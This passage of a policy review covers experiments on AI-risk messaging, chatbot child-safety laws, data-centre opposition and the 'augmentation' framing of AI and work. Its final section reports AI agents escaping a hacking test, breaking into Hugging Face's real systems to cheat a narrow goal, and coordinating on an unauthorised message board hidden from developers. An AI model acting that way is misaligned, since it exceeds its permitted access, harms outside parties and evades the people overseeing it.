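Each person sees 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 messages appears about 3.3 times per person. Suppose 900 people take part. Each message then appears 3,000 times. The 13,500 questions produce 13,500 "most" choices and 13,500 "least" choices, an average of 750 of each per message. The table gives invented results for three of the messages. Its last two columns show how many people would sign a petition after reading each message, in two imaginary countries where 10 per cent would sign without reading a message.

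| Message (invented figures) | Picked as most | Picked as least | Score | Would sign, country A | Would sign, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 1,200 | 450 | +0.25 | 30% | 11% |
| An average message | 750 | 750 | 0 | 28% | 8% |
| Extinction | 450 | 1,200 | −0.25 | 26% | 5% |

In country A, the extinction message adds 16 points to the share who sign, almost as much as the message about jobs, while in country B it makes people less likely to sign. People in both countries could still rank the messages in the same order and produce the same scores, so a campaigner can't tell from the scores which country they are in. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the 18 scores have to average zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all of them persuade people.

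The ranking is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, provided people can predict what would make them act. It is doubtful that they can do so for messages about jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, and their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they had no obvious motive to make the extinction message look bad, though a marketing group benefits from the conclusion that the movement needs better marketing.

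### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people respond badly to extinction warnings, but acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

Their first reason, the weakest of the three, is that people avoid reminders of their own death. Terror management theory holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, so they would dismiss a warning that everyone will die. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with about 2,200 participants for Many Labs 4, published in 2022, they found no effect. The theory also fits the message test poorly, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction did fairly well and the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves. In health experiments, frightening messages usually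 persuade people, and Americans said they were more willing to act after watching *The Day After*.

The second reason is exponential growth bias. People, including highly educated ones, underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments support this well, and the bias may explain why many people do not expect dangerous AI soon. It does not explain the ranking, though, because warnings of mass unemployment also depend on AI improving quickly.

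The third is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Psychologists have found this many times, but the effect is on memory, and people can remember a warning without acting on it. There is some evidence that personal relevance also affects political views. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety over innovation more strongly. This doesn't show that relevance caused the preference, because people who were already worried about AI may also be more likely to expect it to affect them.

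*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did test cause and effect, though on other subjects. Some participants used an AI system to help them write a story about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated. Compared with the expert's story, the personal one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing could have been due to chance. So campaigners can probably make a remote danger feel closer, but they can't count on that to change which policies people support.

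A real example may help a message more than a personal one. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Before the second round, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says that describing this incident made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had earlier thought it was conjecture. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, and a few focus groups can't show how much each change mattered. But the result fits the history of nuclear protest, in which campaigners could point to Hiroshima.

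### What other experiments found

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that, unlike the message ranking, had a control group. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about existential risk from AI, or no article. All three articles increased support for regulation. The frightening one raised people's estimates of the risk most, while a more hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. These results are much closer to country A than to country B, at least for attitudes right after reading. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found that extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe.

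In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered objections and questions for 45 minutes. Roughly 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

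People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unlike the general public. In a 2023 survey that asked a similar question, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 per cent. The Harvard event had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and the second survey came straight after the event. Still, at least some people listened to the argument for an hour and came away more worried, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people instinctively reject talk of extinction.

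Environmental messages can change beliefs about AI a great deal and policy preferences much less. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, or nothing. They measured answers on scales from −100 to 100:

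| Outcome | Average with no message | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | not given here | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The messages had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. The positive message moved support for subsidies much more than the negative one moved support for regulation. One reason may be that the positive message described energy savings in buildings, which is what the subsidy was for, while the negative message was about AI in general. The negative message also lowered people's expected use of chatbots, but did not make them less interested in AI-enabled appliances. Brodeur and colleagues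 measured only what people said they wanted or would do.

People's actions can differ greatly from what they say they will do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. Participants could then sign petitions on the website Change.org. About 43 per cent said they would sign one, but about 3 per cent did.

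The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared by a follow-up about two months later. Battiston and colleagues could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so they could test only the effect on whether people said they would sign. The result is still discouraging for campaigners who expected warnings about jobs to make people act as well as agree.

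Social Change Lab ran a larger comparison of harms in Britain in March 2026. Researchers had 3,467 adults each read about one of AI's harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, a far higher share than in the Change.org study, perhaps because signing was easier. That figure combines people who read about different harms, so it does not show which message produced the signatures. The index also seems to set the best-performing harm at 100, in which case extinction's score of 14 is again only relative to the other harms.

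Extinction did badly in both the American and British comparisons, so its low rank is fairly credible. The rest of the order is less settled. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in Britain. Messages about harm to children did very well in the American test, but the British index had no separate score for that harm.

### Chatbots and children

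Children's safety has had the clearest effect on the law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

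Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches over these years. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023, and barely changed around the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Raine case, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide". Google's figures are relative and volatile, but in this case officials and companies also responded. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

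California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had already adopted a narrower rule. Later in October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide. In Britain, the government moved to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people.

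This happened quickly partly because of sympathy for children, but also because the parents could name a product and a company, and courts gave them a way to act without waiting for a legislature. Campaigners had also spent years drafting rules to protect children from social media, so the policy stream, in Kingdon's terms, already held proposals that legislators could adapt. Job loss ranked higher in the message test, but seems to have led to much less legislation by mid-2026. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects. But people who worry about jobs disagree about whether they want retraining, taxes, shorter hours or limits on automation.

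Even child safety had limits as a framing. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might amount to a ban on children using such products. Industry groups had lobbied hard against the bill. As with the two bills on catastrophic risk, Newsom signed the one that required less of companies.

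### Data centres

Opposition to AI data centres grew without much help from AI safety groups. Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed the data centre. Opponents most often mentioned water, energy, land, noise, pollution and the lack of local consent.

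*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states. It says local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals include projects that may go ahead later. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* reports that legislators in Washington proposed a federal moratorium on certain new data centres, pending an assessment of their effects on communities and the environment.

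The same post contrasts a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is a bit unfair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. But local campaigns do have an advantage. A town board can refuse permission, its members live nearby, and residents can see whether they have won. Witte's model of fear would predict more action here, since people have a realistic way to remove the danger. Opponents of nuclear power also made progress when they found courts and states that could delay a reactor.

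### Would this make catastrophe less likely?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They warn that legislators might stop at age limits and symbolic bans, or that companies might organise against the campaign and call it a moral panic.

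So far, the companion-chatbot laws contain few of the rules sought by people worried about catastrophic AI risk. SB 243 gives people a right to sue and makes companies publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users, but it does not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. Age limits do even less to address those dangers, because keeping children from using a model does not change what it can do. Consumer product laws also tend not to cover models that a company uses only internally.

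Liability could have broader effects. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child through addictive design, and similar rulings about chatbots would give AI companies a reason to test their products more thoroughly. That incentive is weaker for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

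Supporters of the strategy also cite Britain's Online Safety Act. It grew out of cases such as that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself after seeing harmful material online, and ministers have since widened it several times. The Act shows that a law prompted by one kind of tragedy can expand. But most of the additions have concerned what people see and do online, which is very different from supervising how companies train AI models.

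Opposition to data centres could slow AI development if it made computing power scarce enough, but a refusal in one county may just send the project to another county or abroad. Most opponents want lower bills, less noise and a fair share of the water, and a company can meet those demands by paying for its own power supply without making its models any safer. A national moratorium would do more to slow development, though it would leave existing data centres running.

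The best evidence for spillover comes from the fight over federal pre-emption. Child-safety groups helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, which left California and New York free to pass their laws on catastrophic risk. Engagious also found that people supported measures such as government testing and incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

But President Trump's later order against state AI laws exempted those on child safety. If the administration can satisfy parents without limiting dangerous models, campaigners who want those limits may lose their most persuasive allies.

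## The augmentation framing, from 1960 to 2026

The augmentation framing starts from what AI could add to people's abilities, whereas most of the messages that campaigners tested in 2025 and 2026 described something AI might take away, such as a job or a child's safety. Companies and politicians like the framing's language, but few have adopted the policies its main advocates want.

### From Licklider to the "Turing Trap"

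In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together so closely that "the resulting partnership will think as no human brain has ever thought". He had kept a record of his working time and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. A computer could take over that part. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and that the period of symbiosis before then could last 10 years or 500.

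The engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the idea its usual name in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco what his group had built, including the mouse, linked documents and shared editing over a video link. The Pentagon's research agency, where Licklider had begun running the computing office in 1962, provided much of the money. Licklider also funded research on AI, so the government didn't have to choose between machines that helped people and machines that imitated them. At this stage, the framing needed the support of only a few officials.

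Companies began to talk about augmentation when people began to worry about AI and jobs. In January 2017 IBM published principles saying its AI was meant to augment human intelligence, and its executives often said "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American Medical Association adopted the same phrase in 2018. The phrase did not commit IBM to anything on employment, and in May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI and automation could replace 30 per cent of the company's back-office roles, or about 7,800 jobs, within five years.

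The economist Erik Brynjolfsson turned the idea into an argument about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He thought AI researchers had concentrated too much on imitating people, a goal he traced to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for human in conversation. He argued that a machine that imitates workers can replace them, and that replaceable workers lose bargaining power and eventually political influence. They are then trapped, because they depend on the machines' owners and can't make those owners change course. Workers who use machines to do new things are still needed, so they can insist on a share of the proceeds. Brynjolfsson also thought imitation was unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but they still wouldn't have had vaccines or aircraft.

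### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, offered the fullest policy programme so far. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise earns a lot only if it is both useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

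They distinguish five kinds of technology:

| Kind | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automation | Moves tasks from workers to machines | A robot that installs cables | No |
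| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's tasks | A clip-on blood-oxygen monitor | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Yes |

Technology that augments labour in the economists' sense therefore fails their test, or at least does not clearly pass it. When a company says its product "augments" staff, it often means only that the staff will do the same work faster.

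Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such detailed instructions that an untrained person could do the repairs, which would push down mechanics' pay. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rarer faults, though it also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any workers to undercut. Only the third is unambiguously pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit such tools may be rare.

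There is better evidence that new tasks matter over the long run. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940. But most of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, and the factory and office workers who lost jobs to automation often lacked the education these required.

### Augmentation and the number of jobs

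Making workers more productive does not by itself determine what happens to employment. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each write 10 reports a month, and it sells all 1,000. If a new tool lets each employee write 15, the number of employees the company needs is its monthly sales divided by 15.

| Change in sales | Reports sold | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 67 |
| +20% | 1,200 | 80 |
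| +50% | 1,500 | 100 |
| +80% | 1,800 | 120 |

The tool helps each employee equally in every row, but employment falls by a fifth if sales rise 20 per cent and grows by a fifth if they rise 80 per cent, so the outcome depends on how much more customers buy. If wages are the only cost and the company passes on the whole saving, its price falls by a third. Employment is then multiplied by 1.5^(ε − 1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. Employment falls to 80 employees at an elasticity of 0.45, rises to 120 at 1.45, and stays the same at exactly 1.

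The same industry can move from one case to the other. The economist James Bessen found that in the nineteenth century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold much better. Once people had enough cloth, further improvements reduced the number of jobs. Job growth in an industry may also not help the people who had the old jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that British weavers' earnings fell by about two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

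Employers may also keep the gains from workers who stay. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers and told a random selection of them how much of their profession's work software could already do. Experts estimated that it could do 100 per cent of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62 per cent of an adviser's. The firms that learned this expected higher revenue and profit, but hardly any extra wage growth and no change in hiring. A national fee schedule largely fixes their prices, so the extra revenue would have to come from each clerk serving more clients. The survey covers only expectations in one regulated profession, but those expectations imply that staff would become more productive, keep their jobs and receive little of the extra money.

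### Market failures and nine policies

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too little pro-worker AI for several reasons. Managers may automate to weaken a union, or to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Large developers already have customers and business models built around automation, and start-ups design products that those developers will want to buy. Many AI researchers see artificial general intelligence, a machine that exceeds all human abilities, as the highest goal of their field.

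They suggest nine directions for policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to favour tools that help nurses, teachers and similar workers.
2. Build expertise on AI inside government.
3. Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
4. Run prize competitions for useful tools.
5. Tax hiring and training on the same terms as equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
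7. Give workers more say in how employers use AI.
8. Give workers and creators legal rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.
9. Loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners, for instance, can do some of a doctor's work with AI's help.

The first item is probably the most practical, because government already pays for 43 per cent of American health care and 92 per cent of school spending. But the list is diffuse as a response frame. Several items would make sense without AI, and no single bill could contain them all. The last item also encourages the expertise-levelling that the economists decline to call clearly pro-worker. The American Medical Association is a powerful opponent of that item. It favours the phrase "augmented intelligence" but has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades.

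Congress has moved the other way on tax. Its July 2025 budget law, passed after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which makes machines cheaper relative to people.

### The critics

The economist Joshua Gans wrote that the paper had "very much annoyed" him. His main objection was that its definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people a capability tends to make that capability worth less. Universal schooling, for example, removed the premium that literate people earned when few others could read, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Gans also thought the economists had not clearly identified the market failure, and called their proposals a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies".

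*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), repeats these points and adds that officials can't predict how a technology will affect work. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other duties. A government that designed technology around today's jobs might prevent new ones from appearing. AEI would rather have the government pay for training, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets.

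The original paper contains a partial reply to Gans. Acemoglu and colleagues write that technologies that fail their test can still be good for society, and they list lower prices and new openings for novices among the benefits of levelling. The paradox also disappears if demand for an ability grows faster than the number of people who have it, as in the last row of the reports example. The comparison with education still shows that "pro-worker" is a confusing label for a test that universal schooling might fail.

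The complaint about market failure is less fair. Suppose a team's output sells for $100, and its members earn $70 in total but could earn only $50 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $60 raises the company's profit from $30 to $40. But the machine costs $60 and frees people whose work elsewhere is worth only $50, so the economy is $10 worse off. Economists would call that a market failure, although it is hard to know how common such cases are. Taxes are another plausible distortion. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that removing the American tax system's bias against labour would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

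AEI's objection about prediction is the hardest to answer, and some of the best evidence for it is in the paper it criticises. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an app that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results, and criticise the one Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology and that the difference lies in the employer's intentions. An official who awards a grant for an app like the cleaners' could therefore easily end up funding one like Amazon's. But the cash machine is a poor reason for optimism, because the number of American bank tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone.

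Acemoglu and colleagues argue that current AI is better suited to collaboration than automation because it makes mistakes. A doctor can use a fallible adviser, but nobody wants a fallible robot surgeon working alone. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, a problem that neither critic stresses. The economists think machines that outdo people at everything are a distant prospect, and they advise governments to prepare for several futures, which is sensible even if they are wrong about the timing.

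### What politicians mean by opportunity

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, provide the broadest evidence on which of these ideas politicians have taken up. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a word search and a language model to narrow these to 5,317 speeches about AI and work. They then used the model to record whether each speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what response it proposed. The model's judgements of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's 97.8 per cent of the time.

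Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 per cent. The party families differed much more in what they said about the subject than in how often they discussed it. The table's percentages are shares of speeches with a clear view, and one speech could mention both threat and opportunity.

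| Party family | View of AI and work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right | Opportunity in roughly 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment, with a good deal of regulation |
| Green | Threat more often than opportunity | Evenly split between enablement and regulation |
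| Radical left | Threat in about 90%, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |

Radical-right politicians have mostly talked about AI in terms of national strength, and left the defence of threatened workers to the left. This is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were also somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition.

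The 55.2 per cent mostly reflects the innovation framing rather than augmentation. Chueri and Törnberg counted claims that AI would augment workers as part of "opportunity", along with claims about productivity and modernisation. In the opportunity speeches, 38 per cent of the content concerned competitiveness and innovation, and 35 per cent concerned productivity, job creation and labour shortages. The largest topic within enablement was growth and national investment. Politicians were mostly asking for more AI, whereas Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu want a different kind of AI.

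The categories don't allow a separate figure for augmentation, because the nine policies would be spread across them, with research grants under enablement and a say for workers under regulation. Speeches are also only indirect evidence of policy, and those on AI and work made up less than 1 per cent of all speeches even in 2026. But the same borrowing of language appears in policy documents. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Its measures for workers were mainly training and research on the labour market, and nothing in it would make a company choose a tool that complements its staff over one that replaces them.

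### What workers want

Workers like some automation. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they did on a computer. For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, the average worker was positive about having AI do the whole task, even after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The usual reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 per cent.

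Shao and colleagues also used a five-point scale of human involvement, from none to essential. The middle point, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45.2 per cent of the occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Supporters of augmentation like these results, but the survey asked how much collaboration a task would need to go well, not how much workers would like. Some workers may have chosen partnership because they did not trust AI to do the job alone. Among those who expressed worries, 45 per cent mentioned AI's reliability and 23 per cent mentioned losing their jobs. If reliability was the main reason, workers could choose partnership less often as AI improves.

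Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked people more directly what they would hand over to AI. Their 289 American participants, all of whom had used AI, were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health, emotional support or professional work. Many were happy for AI to do most of a task if they kept the final say. Participants who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation.

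That last concern applies to augmentation too, because a tool can make someone much more productive while taking over the part of the job they enjoy and leaving them to spend the day checking its work. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers for *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* and found that the tasks most exposed to AI were the ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom.

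Expectations also differ by income. In a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, one-third of American workers expected AI to improve their jobs, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*. The share was four in ten among people earning at least $100,000 and 19 per cent among those earning under $50,000. A politician who promises that AI will make everyone more capable is therefore describing something that well-paid people are more likely than low-paid people to expect already.

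### Does the wording change minds?

The available experiments compare good and bad news about AI and work, but none isolates the word "augment". The closest is a petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, which included a balanced statement from a fictitious politician who described AI's effects on jobs as uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. This statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points and support for innovation tax credits by 3.6 points. A purely optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points. Advocates of augmentation who talk only about the benefits may therefore weaken support for their own policies.

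The balanced position was also the most popular among people who signed a petition, with 52 per cent choosing it, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. But reading the balanced statement did not make people more willing to sign, and its effects on opinion soon faded.

Other studies also suggest that information about automation changes opinions of the technology more easily than opinions of policy. In Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, Magistro and Lee-Whiting found that telling people about the benefits and drawbacks of automation changed how fair they thought it was for a company to automate, but their policy preferences stayed fairly fixed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation and jobs. The findings eased their worries but moved their demand for policy in opposite directions, depending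 on their prior beliefs.

An appeal to fairness may do more to shift opinion. Jeffrey, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that people who learned their own jobs were vulnerable to automation did not become more supportive of redistribution. Rhetoric presenting the resulting inequality as unfair, however, increased support for several redistributive policies. Such an appeal fits Brynjolfsson's argument about who holds power better than it fits a company's promise of helpful tools.

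People can also like AI and still want protection from its effects. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about it and felt no more at risk, yet they supported progressive social policy more than people who had not used it. One experiment gives politicians a reason to prefer hopeful language. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, people who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to engage politically with AI, than people who read that it would create jobs.

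### Making people more intelligent

Some people who fear extinction want to augment human intelligence much more literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and have suggested using the time to make some people considerably more intelligent, in the hope that they could work out how to build it safely. Pro-worker AI, by contrast, requires companies to keep developing AI, and its advocates mostly want to influence what those companies build.

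Proposed methods include selecting embryos, editing genes and connecting brains to computers. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to about 11 points of IQ if geneticists could predict intelligence well. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors then available. Larger gains would need better predictors, repeated selection or gene editing. Children born this way would need about two decades to grow up, so the plan depends on a very long halt to AI development.

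Brain implants could in principle help adults sooner. Elon Musk helped found the company Neuralink in 2016 and has argued that people may have to merge with AI to keep up with it. In January 2024, the company put its first implant into a person, to let a paralysed man control a computer. An implant that makes a healthy person more intelligent remains speculative.

Enhancement has few of the political advantages of pro-worker AI. Voters can picture a better tool for a nurse, but choosing children for their intelligence reminds many people of eugenics, and religious conservatives and disability campaigners would oppose it. Most relevant law also restricts it. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, and British fertility clinics may not choose embryos for their predicted intelligence.

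## Alarm, dismissal and new bills, July to December 2026

Politicians had promised that AI would make workers more capable, and campaigners had warned that it would kill everyone. Both were mostly describing the future, but in July 2026 there was an incident that the campaigners could cite. By mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. By early December members of Congress had put forward several demanding AI bills, but none had become law.

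### From the break-in to the "hoax" remark

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), was that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and found secret information they could use to cheat. In August, the independent evaluation group METR estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models with access to such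 a board for months and noticed only after the break-in.

The break-in was an odd focusing event because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. People who followed AI closely became much more alarmed over the summer, especially after Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside systems during tests. But the alarm did not reach most of the public until September, when a researcher resigned.

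On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI under control, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

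Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, asks why a junior researcher made such an impression with claims that Nick Bostrom and others had been making for years. He suggests that people were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing. The break-in probably helped, since Coxon cited that summer's incidents as evidence. Participants in Engagious's July and August focus groups had also found catastrophe more plausible after hearing about Hugging Face.

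On 12 September Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And a swarm as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
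2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. American companies might need exemptions from competition law to do this.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

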